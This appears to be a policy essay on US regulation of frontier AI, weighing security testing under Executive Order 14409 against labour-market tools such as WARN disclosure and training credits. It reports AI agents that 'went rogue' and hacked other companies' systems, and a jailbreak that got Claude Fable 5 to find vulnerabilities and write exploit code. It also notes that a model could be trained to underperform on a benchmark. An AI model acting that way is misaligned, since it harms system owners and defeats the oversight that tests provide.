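# Whether the national-security and labour-market effects of AI need separate regulatory instruments

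## Two effects of AI and what it means to regulate them separately

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) affects both national security and people's work. A model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can also do part of the job of the programmers who wrote it. Governments have begun to respond to both effects, and they face the question of whether one legal tool should cover both or each needs its own. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which several bills in the US Congress define as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Much of it also concerns pre-release testing, in which a government, or someone acting for it, examines a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the public can use the model.

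### National-security effects

A national-security effect is a change in what a state, a group or a single person can do to harm a country on a large scale, or in how well the country can defend itself. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across many targets, or evading human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

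Of the items on the list, cyberattack has the most visible evidence. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, identified more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in a single month. Maintainers can use these findings to patch their programs and attackers can use them to break in, so a government has reason to want some people to have this capability and to keep it from others.

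Foreign states may also steal AI models. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, so anyone who copies them has the model for most purposes. Biden's order therefore made companies report who held the weights of dual-use models and how they protected them. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the current federal order on frontier models and cybersecurity, also lists theft by adversaries as a concern. A rival may not need the weights to copy a model's capabilities. Lau and colleagues note that Anthropic has accused the Chinese start-up DeepSeek of trying to extract capabilities from its Claude models.

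Whether loss of control belongs here is disputed. The term means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Biden's definition included something close to this, but Order 14409 uses cyber capability alone to determine which models fall within the testing framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from outside attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the order by proposing mandatory third-party tests for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control and autonomous self-improvement.

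In September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they agreed to work to keep their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways".

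There is good reason to count loss of control as a security effect, because an intrusion that nobody ordered can do its victim the same damage as one that a criminal ordered. The reason to hesitate is that security agencies exist largely to deal with adversaries, and here there may be none. This disagreement matters less for the choice of instrument than one might expect, because tests for loss of control and tests for cyber skill examine the same AI model, and there is the same reason to run both before release.

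### Labour-market effects

A labour-market effect is a change in the number, pay or quality of jobs. People worry most about displacement, which is the loss of jobs, hours or wages because AI does work that people did. Displacement can happen without layoffs. If a firm stops hiring beginners, graduates find fewer entry-level jobs, and some years later the occupation may run short of experienced people. For workers who keep their jobs, pay can fall if AI reduces the demand for their skills, or rise if AI makes them more productive.

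Job quality is the vaguest of these effects, and Executive Order 14110 shows some of its range. In it, Biden warned against AI that brings undue surveillance or new health and safety risks into the workplace. He also directed the Labor Department to make clear that employers who use AI to monitor staff or augment their work must still pay them for all hours worked.

Displacement is easy to confuse with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure is not a forecast of job losses, because the same level of exposure can have different outcomes. An accountant whose work now takes half the time may lose the job, take on twice as many clients or charge less.

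Cyberattacks and weapons development involve misuse or malfunction, whereas a lawful business can displace workers with a model that works as advertised. A security agency would not see anything in that process as an incident.

The two categories overlap slightly. A cyberattack that closes a factory, for example, puts people out of work. The definition of a dual-use model in Biden's executive order also mentioned risks to "national economic security", a phrase that looks wide enough to include mass unemployment. But neither the order's three examples nor the test results that companies had to report in the interim concerned jobs. The test results covered biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events and self-replication.

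### The five parts of a regulatory instrument

A regulatory instrument is a specific legal or administrative tool for reaching a policy goal, such as a test requirement, a disclosure duty, a tax or an insurance benefit. Five features help in comparing such different tools: whom each one binds, what triggers it, what information it needs, what actions it can require and who runs it.

Section 4.2 of Order 14110, for example, required companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for flaws or harmful behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The section only authorised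 reporting requirements and gave Commerce, which ran the scheme, no power to stop a release.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A threshold like this reflects a judgement about where the danger lies, so it may be useless for a different danger. For example, counting computing operations would not help decide which workers qualify for retraining.

A model test and an unemployment benefit differ on all five parts. The table below compares the test framework in Order 14409 with US unemployment insurance, which the states and the federal government run jointly.

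| Part | Model test under Order 14409 | US unemployment insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody; developers choose whether to take part | Employers, who pay a payroll tax, and claimants, who must meet conditions |
| What triggers it | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | A worker's loss of a job, generally through no fault of their own |
| What information it needs | Performance on a classified benchmark; access to the model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners | The worker's past earnings and the reason the job ended |
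| What it can order | No licence or delay; officials help choose which partners get early access | Weekly payments for a limited time, and the taxes that fund them |
| Who runs it | The National Security Agency sets the threshold; Treasury and Homeland Security share the design of the framework | State agencies, with oversight from the Labor Department |

The row on information matters most for what follows. Each tool can run without the other's data. An official deciding a benefit claim does not ordinarily need to know whether AI contributed to the layoff, and an analyst measuring a model's cyber skill does not need to know whose work the model will later do.

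A single instrument might still cover both effects. A legislature could write a release condition (a legal requirement that a developer must meet before deploying a model) that includes both a weapons test and an employment forecast. The forecast would have to be ready before any employer had used the released model. Only evidence, not the definition of an instrument, can show whether anyone could make such a forecast well enough to act on it.

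### Three senses of "separate"

People who want to regulate the two effects separately may mean any of three things. They may want separate tools, with different triggers and powers. They may want separate agencies, so that one tests models for weapons risk and another looks after displaced workers. Or they may want separate laws, which Congress would debate, pass and repeal independently of each other.

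Regulating the two effects separately can mean using separate laws, separate tools or separate agencies, and these do not have to go together. Congress could pass a single statute that gives separate tools to separate agencies, with the Commerce Department testing models and the Labor Department supporting displaced workers. It could also pass two statutes and have a new AI department administer both.

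The distinction matters because an argument for one kind of separation often doesn't support another. If a biological-weapons test provides no information about unemployment, that is a reason for separate tools, but both tools could still be in the same statute. A single law might even be necessary if help for workers can only get through Congress attached to a security bill. Someone could accept both arguments and support one law that contains separate tools.

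### How US policy has divided the two

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, covered both effects in separate sections. Safety and security came first among its eight principles, and support for workers was another. Section 4 contained the reporting scheme for dual-use models, mainly under the Commerce Department. Section 6, "Supporting Workers", fell mainly to the Labor Department. The Secretary of Labor had 180 days to report on how well federal agencies could help workers displaced by AI, including through unemployment insurance, and to publish best practices for employers on displacement, job quality and the collection of data about staff. The chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers had the same time to report on AI's labour-market effects.

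The two sections also differed in legal force. Biden based the reporting scheme on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president certain powers over industry in the interest of national defence, so the scheme could place duties on private companies. Section 6 placed no new duties on employers. It produced reports, guidance about existing wage law, and principles that agencies were to consider encouraging. A president generally needs Congress to go further on employment, and this difference in existing law is part of the reason that security rules have moved faster.

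The arrangement lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it by an order of January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as he reported in a letter to the Speaker of the House (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). A further order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

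*America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, also covers both effects in a single document, but it lists them under separate pillars. "Empower American Workers in the Age of AI" is in Pillar I, on innovation, and the evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks is in Pillar III, on international diplomacy and security.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, has separate sections on workers and security. The worker section recommends an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to regularly analyse AI's effect on the labour market and plan for a range of possible impacts. It also recommends money for rapid retraining and pilot projects on, among other things, the changing skills that entry-level jobs require. It builds on two orders of April 2025, one on AI education for young people and one on skilled trades.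 The security section recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, lead on testing and evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks in partnership with their developers. Both sections make recommendations to government departments, and neither would oblige a developer or an employer to do anything.

Whether the plan gives the two effects to separate agencies depends on whether one counts departments or offices. The Commerce Department works on both effects, but through different offices. It houses CAISI and also the Census Bureau, which, under the plan, would help study AI adoption, displacement and wages. The two lines of work come closest in a different part of Pillar I, which recommends that Commerce's standards institute, CAISI's parent, lead efforts to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields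 such as healthcare and agriculture. These measurements have an obvious bearing on jobs, though the plan presents them as a way to speed up adoption.

Federal action on frontier models since then has concentrated on security. Order 14409 of June 2026 does not address job losses. The commitments The Straits Times reported from the September accord concern audits, internal controls and hacking. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups it will consult as consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The list does not include labour unions, whose views Biden had told agencies to take into account. Congress has considered bills on AI and employment separately.

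### Three positions

Supporters of separate instruments hold that each effect needs its own tool, trigger and expert agency, and that model tests should remain security tests. Supporters of a combined regime want one instrument, run by one body, that makes developers answer for both security and employment effects before or after release. An intermediate approach would have Congress address both effects in one statute but give each its own tools and administrators. Executive Order 14110 is the nearest American precedent for this approach, although a new president could cancel the order with a signature, whereas repealing a statute takes an act of Congress.

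## How the US government tests frontier models before release

All three positions depend partly on what government testing can do. US testing began without a statute and grew out of agreements between a small Commerce Department office and the AI companies, an executive order in June 2026, and an abrupt use of export-control law ten days later.

### The first agreements

CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI signed early agreements under which NIST would "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let government evaluators examine models for national-security risks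 before release, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), an online reference site. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized fast innovation.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting on the tests or include every frontier developer. Because they were agreements rather than regulations, CAISI could tell a company what it had found, but the company decided what to do about it.

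### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Defense Department (the "Department of War" in the order) 60 days to set up the testing scheme.

Officials first had to build a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring models. It is classified and covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". They then had to choose the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic-intelligence agency, makes this determination. Those consulted include the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.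 Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The next steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order defines this period as the 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Public release comes later, although news reports often describe the period as the 30 days before public release.

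The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let defenders, such as banks, patch their own software before criminals get the same model. Section 2 of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might get access to covered models. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate how software vulnerabilities are found and patches distributed.

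Crossing the threshold does not mean that a model has failed a test, because the order sets no pass mark and includes no step at which officials decide whether a release is safe. Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause means only that Section 3 creates no power to license models. Section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give a department, so an agency could still restrict a model if an older statute allowed it.

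The tests do not cover employment, and the order does not name the Labor Department. The order's provision most relevant to jobs is an instruction to expand the routes by which cybersecurity specialists enter government service.

The order also gave CAISI a smaller formal role than its earlier agreements might have suggested. The Commerce Department is only one of several bodies to consult, through the director of NIST. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from an AI-risk non-profit, relays reports that some officials had wanted the traditional security agencies to handle this work and that, days after the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

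### The export controls of June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 has far stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

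The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

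If those results are right, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. But the results come from the company whose product was off the market, and they concern a single jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release. If people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, they would have much of what Anthropic was holding back.

Officials have not published their evidence in enough detail to settle this. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. At a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), he denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both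 the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

#### The legal basis

Commerce cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can send this notice, known as an "is-informed" letter, privately. Kessler told the committee that, unlike a licence, the letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

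Neither provision fits the case well. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also consistently held that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying so were still on its website. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. The firm accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

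The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar view from the wording of the regulations. Giving technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and a person who types a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or code. The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. At that scale, access begins to look like a transfer. The essay counters that the regulations do not treat sharing ordinary software's object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work back from it to the source code.

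On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

#### How the episode ended

The two sides settled the matter by negotiation. On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

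In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, commit staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a common industry standard.

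OpenAI had a similar but milder experience in late June, when two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, but said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general release on July 9.

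A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

### How voluntary the scheme is

The official was legally right about the order, but the June letter changed what it means for a company to refuse. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread and that any developer thinking of bypassing the order's process now knows this, a clear warning that refusing may have consequences.

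The evidence that this threat influenced OpenAI is weaker. Axios's source said that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that the administration made the request because of GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability, not because it was taking a tougher approach. OpenAI might have agreed without the threat, but it received the request about two weeks after Commerce had effectively taken a competitor's best models off the market, and it could not have ignored that.

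The threat also has limits. Export controls concern foreigners, and the letter removed Fable 5 from the American market only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. A company that verified users' nationality at sign-up could keep its American customers. A court might also reject Commerce's reading of the law. Both provisions concern national security, so neither gives officials a basis for holding back a model because of the jobs it might replace.

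Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that it had received a letter with no details of the concern and an order that took effect at once. At the hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to major policy being made through private letters to individual companies, and Representative Pramila Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases to follow but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

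### The unpublished framework

The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of August 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went over the framework with a larger group that also included Meta and Nvidia. Microsoft was there too, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

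The scheme's benchmark and threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House decided not to publish it. An official told Axios that just because a document was unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes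 sense because further training or new safeguards could make an earlier result worthless.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap because no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and add a classifier to it. Testing before release therefore matters most for open models, at least for those with dangerous capabilities. The administration might want the exemption for practical reasons, although these do not reduce the risk. A period of government review and limited access is hard to reconcile with a model meant for everyone, and American developers of open models compete with Chinese ones that would not take part.

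The NSA may want a wider scheme. In late August a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the programme.

It is also unclear who the trusted partners are and whether they can include foreign governments. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Semafor pointed out at the time that companies that were not at the August meeting may have to decide whether to opt in to rules they have not seen.

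By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The framework's critics included Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of government power. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had still not published the document on September 10.

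There are good reasons to classify a cyber benchmark. A developer who had seen the tasks could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and some tasks might reveal weaknesses in real systems. Neither reason applies to the rules on who may become a trusted partner or what happens during the 30 days. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

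### Objections to the tests

The most detailed criticism of the testing procedure comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu. The NSA's director both sets the classified benchmark for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this weakens the scheme's credibility, because nobody outside has the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The threshold could be so high that dangerous models escape review, or so low that companies submit models unnecessarily.

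The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. This need not bias the NSA's tests, but the agency judging how dangerous a model is may also want to use it for the same abilities that make it dangerous.

Liu would have federally funded research and development centres assess the evaluation standards, while cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

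Another layer of review would take time and money, but Liu responds that these centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The proposal would also keep the benchmark secret, which makes it hard to reject on security grounds. Its weakness is that the centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and would designate the centres. They could catch technical errors but would be less able to challenge the department's priorities.

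The NSA has to consult other offices, and officials from several of them reportedly join the review. This supports the present arrangement, but those offices cannot overrule the director.

Another objection is that companies may decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the possible gaps in coverage, along with criteria that are too narrow. So far the largest developers have cooperated, and Google said publicly in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. These developers have commercial reasons to cooperate, because a government review may reassure customers and makes a sudden order like the one in June less likely. But those reasons are strongest for companies that sell closed models to large American businesses, and weak for foreign developers or those that plan to publish their models' weights.

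The Congressional Research Service also warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks. The Fable 5 case gives this warning some support. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Within three days of the release, the government was acting on a jailbreak the Amazon researchers had found.

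A longer test probably would not have solved the problem, though. Anthropic says that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and once a model is public, far more people try to break it than any government could employ. A period of limited release to trusted partners can also follow the 30 days. For GPT-5.6, that period lasted about two weeks, and testing continued throughout. A longer review before release would probably find some more flaws, but the rest will only be found in use, so the government also needs a more predictable way to act after release than the June letter.

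Testing itself creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that it brings together data on cyber threats and sensitive details about the models in federal systems, which would make those systems an attractive target.

### Who will run the tests

Congress may establish CAISI in law. On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the new amount "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the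 work would cost. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the question to delay the bill.

A statute would protect CAISI from a president who wanted to abolish it by order. It would not necessarily return the lead in testing to the centre, because Order 14409 lets the NSA decide which models are covered. CAISI may have lost less of its role in practice than the order suggests, since it tested both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5's safeguards after Trump signed it. Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine the centre's authorisation with frontier-safety rules and monitoring of AI's effects on the workforce.

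The newest body involved is the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its role in testing models is unclear, but two of its members are connected to the tests through their other jobs. Bessent's department shares responsibility for the voluntary framework, and Clayton coordinates the work of the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

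Clayton's new role extends well beyond security and includes leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton could therefore handle both job losses and cyber threats, but the benchmark that Order 14409 created would provide information only about the cyber threats.

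## The policy tools proposed for employment effects

The government runs its cyber tests on a model before the model's release. The tools that members of Congress have proposed for workers would be used once businesses are using AI, and would apply mainly to employers, benefit claimants and taxpayers.

| Tool | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Large employers, or only those that volunteer | A reporting date or a survey | Figures on AI use, hiring and job losses |
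| Layoff disclosure | Employers planning a mass layoff | The layoff | A statement of whether AI played a part |
| Training support | Nobody; employers and training providers apply | An approved course or project | Grants and tax credits |
| Income support | States, which must meet federal standards | A lost job and, for longer benefits, high unemployment | Weekly payments |
| Levies | AI companies, data-centre operators or employers | Revenue, use, profits or layoffs, depending on the tax | Money, often for the other tools |

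*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, assesses six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. They are the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the AI Workforce Training Act, the Workforce of the Future Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. The bills' main priorities are better data and more training.

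GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI or identify the workers whom AI is likely to displace. It also questions whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI's effects were faster or more severe than those of earlier technologies. The first problem affects any tool that treats job losses from AI differently from other job losses. The second is worst for tools that need new courses, staff or money. The larger bills on benefits and taxes, which came after the period GovAI studied, face both problems.

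### Measuring what AI does to jobs

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, proposed by Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on how AI has changed their workforces. According to Particle News' *Hawley, Warner Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Track AI's Workforce Effects Quarterly*, the reports would include positions left unfilled because of automation. The department would publish summaries on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website.

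Counting unfilled positions would capture displacement without layoffs, but the count is difficult. For example, a manager might give ten programmers an AI assistant and not replace two who leave. Without the assistant, the manager might have replaced them, or might still have left the positions unfilled because sales were poor. If nobody knows which is true, the employer cannot reliably report the number the form requires.

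The Workforce Transparency Act, Senate bill 4476, would collect data from companies that volunteer it. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, federal agencies could not draw adverse inferences about a company that declined to take part, though the Labor Secretary could seek an injunction against a participant that knowingly and wilfully misrepresented its data. The bill would also set up a working group on data about entry-level workers, but it provides no direct funding. A voluntary scheme is easier for employers to accept, but companies replacing many workers have the least reason to join, so the figures could understate displacement.

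A third bill would change the government's own statistics. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in December 2025, would add questions to federal surveys about how workplaces use AI and which occupations it affects most. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that it would also let the Labor Department hire AI experts, and require it to track how workers move between affected jobs and to develop benchmarks of which tasks AI may automate. The department would have to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, which Trump's AI Action Plan had already recommended. (Title II of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, also deals with the workforce.)

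At a Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested that statisticians link firms' survey answers about AI to data on their hiring and wages, then compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. This would not require asking employers for their reasons. Palagashvili also wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file, to show which jobs were growing or shrinking.

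This looks more promising than asking managers to name a cause, though it does not remove the problem. Firms that adopt AI early may be richer or faster-growing and might have hired more people anyway, so a researcher would have to compare similar firms over several years. But economists know how to look for errors of this kind, and the method does not depend on a company's willingness to admit that it replaced its staff.

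### Asking employers why they are laying people off

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act generally requires employers with 100 or more full-time workers to give 60 days' notice, known as a WARN notice, before closing a site or carrying out a mass layoff. A layoff usually counts if it affects at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the site's workforce. The employer must notify the workers or their union, the state and the local government, and list the job titles affected. Federal law does not generally require the notice to explain why the jobs are being cut.

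Banks's bill would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. A WARN notice is an obvious place for the disclosure, because employers already have to file one.

If employers must report AI whenever it was "a factor" in layoffs, a cautious lawyer might advise any company that uses a chatbot to tick the box. A "substantial factor" test would exclude trivial contributions without requiring AI to be the only cause, but it would not show how many jobs were lost because of AI. For example, a call centre might lose its biggest client, buy an AI system and lay off 100 people, when it might have cut 60 jobs without the system. The lost contract and the AI system would both be substantial factors, and a ticked box would not show that the system accounted for 40 of the losses.

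New York tried something similar in March 2025, when it added a question to its WARN form about whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs. Employers who answer yes must say whether the technology was AI. Early in 2026, Bloomberg reported that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices since the change had answered yes. They included Amazon, whose chief executive had told staff in June 2025 that AI would probably shrink its corporate workforce.

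The count of zero could mean that AI was displacing few people in New York, or that it was displacing many and employers preferred not to tell the state. The companies were not necessarily lying. Amazon's executive was talking about the future, and a company that overhired in 2021 may have had other reasons for cutting staff in 2025. But ticking the box brings bad publicity and no benefit. Employers have the opposite incentive when they talk to investors, who may prefer news of efficient new software to news of weak demand.

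WARN notices also miss much of what worries people about AI. Palagashvili told the senators that the data on young workers in exposed fields was "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". An employer does not file a notice when it stops recruiting graduates, drops its freelancers or lets a department shrink as people retire. Adding an AI question to the notice would cost little, and a rise in the number of employers ticking it would be informative, but a low number would not show that AI was having little effect on employment.

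### Paying for training

Many recent bills would create training programmes for workers who lose their jobs, as CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) notes. Others would pay employers to train existing staff. The AI Workforce Training Act, a bipartisan House bill, would do this through the tax system. According to Liberty Nation's *New Bill Targets AI in the American Workplace*, a company could claim 30 per cent of approved training costs, up to $2,500 a year for each worker. An employer would reach that limit after spending about $8,300 on one worker and would still pay most of the cost.

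That design gives companies a reason to avoid useless courses, because they pay 70 per cent of the cost. But some of the public money would go to companies that had planned to run the same training anyway. The credit might prevent some displacement by making it cheaper to retrain an accountant than to replace one, but it would do little for people who have already lost their jobs, because they have no employer to claim it.

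Grants can reach people without jobs. The bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, includes grants for paid service jobs that lead to careers relying on human judgement, trust and physical presence. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat and co-sponsor of Banks's bill, is working on a separate bill to bring together educators and employers in each region to offer apprenticeships and credentials.

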